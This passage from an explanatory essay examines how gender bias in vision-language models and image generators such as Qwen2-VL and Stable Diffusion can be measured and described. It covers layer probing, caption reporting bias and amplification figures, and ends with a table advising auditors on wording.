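| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% | Female |

For florists and hairdressers, the female leaning collapsed in the last layers. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same pattern, so instruction training probably didn't create it.

The models do use the information in the middle layers. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, its guesses of "female" for nurses fell from 65% to 30%, although this test had only 20 pictures per occupation. Adding a female direction to the middle layers raised "female" guesses from about 22% to 100% across three other occupations, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

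The middle layers of such a model suggest it believes the florist is a woman, the forced guess suggests a man, and the open description suggests no opinion. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the female association as suppressed, which makes the middle layers sound like the model's real view. But those layers could contain the stereotype that florists are women, while the guess is about this particular person. In one example, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and then guessed "male". A score based on nearness to gendered words can't separate a stereotype about the job from a judgement about the person.

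Forcing a model to guess can also exaggerate a small bias. If the model gives "male" a 55% probability for every picture and always chooses the more likely answer, it will answer "male" every time.

Neither approach to belief settles what, if anything, the model believes. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the mismatch counts against coherence. On Dennett's view, "it thinks the person is a man but avoids saying so" and "it has no view but guesses 'male' when pressed" fit the answers about equally well. An image generator could raise the same problem if its text encoder and its pictures leaned in opposite directions, or if it contained cultural knowledge that plain prompts don't activate.

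### What captions leave out

Part of a default may come from what people leave out of captions. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation try to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, apply this to captions. Someone posting a picture is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. This gap between what a picture shows and what its caption mentions is called reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of captions in a large part of LAION describe spatial relations, and about as few contain a meaningful negation. Training larger models on more data didn't make up for the missing information.

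Colour is an exception. People are less likely to write "yellow banana" than "green banana", because everyone expects bananas to be yellow, but models that learn from pictures as well as text still handle such cases well. Leaving out the colour may even strengthen an image generator's tendency to make bananas yellow, because if people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual, nearly all the pictures captioned just "banana" will show yellow ones.

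Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found the same pattern for gender. In LAION, captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose women appear in 20% of all pictures of mechanics. Among the captions that don't mention gender, their share would be:

(0.20 × 0.32) / (0.20 × 0.32 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 10%

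A generator that learned these captions perfectly would therefore draw women for "a mechanic" half as often as they appear in the training pictures of mechanics.

The researchers compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data for 62 occupations. They measured amplification as the extra distance from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures and 25% of those in the training pictures, so the apparent amplification of the skew was 15 points. The amplification was zero when the comparison included only training pictures whose captions, like the prompt, didn't mention gender. Women made up 10% of the engineers in those pictures and 40% in the pictures whose captions did mention gender.

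Average amplification across occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. Leaving out captions that mentioned gender reduced it to 8.66, and also choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.35. The remaining 4.35 points could partly reflect sampling settings such as guidance.

A generator that draws men in 90% of its pictures of engineers may have accurately learned who usually appears in a picture when the caption says "engineer" and doesn't mention gender. The pictures still misrepresent the profession if more than 10% of engineers are women. But saying "the model believes that nine in ten engineers are men" would mistake a habit of caption writers for the model's opinion about engineering.

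### Wording for an audit report

An auditor can match the wording to the evidence. In the doctor example, with invented figures:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from a plain prompt | "At these settings, 90 of 100 pictures for 'a photo of a doctor' showed people whom our labellers saw as men." | "The model thinks doctors are men." |
| A probe that works on new pictures and beats a control task | "At this layer and step, activations predict the doctor's gender with 85% accuracy." | "This layer decides the doctor's gender." |
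| Edits that change gender when random edits don't | "Changing this feature can change the doctor's gender." | "This feature causes the skew." |
| Edits within the normal range that shift the share of men for the plain prompt | "The generator relies on this information when it draws most doctors as men." | "We found the model's belief about doctors." |
| A comparison with employment statistics | "The pictures show fewer women than there were among doctors in this country in this year." | "The model is wrong about doctors." |
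| Consistent results across rewordings, and sensible responses to new information about doctors | "In these tests, the system behaved as if it took most doctors to be men." | "The model believes doctors are men", without saying what counts as belief. |

Every entry needs the exact prompt, the number of steps and the guidance strength, since changing these settings can change the result. Claims about a single feature should also include the number of dictionaries that contained it, because a dictionary trained with another random seed might not contain it.

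"Assumes" is acceptable if the auditor defines it as a regularity in the pictures, as Orgad and her co-authors do with "implicit assumption." Readers who see only a headline will miss that definition, so "draws most doctors as men" is safer there.
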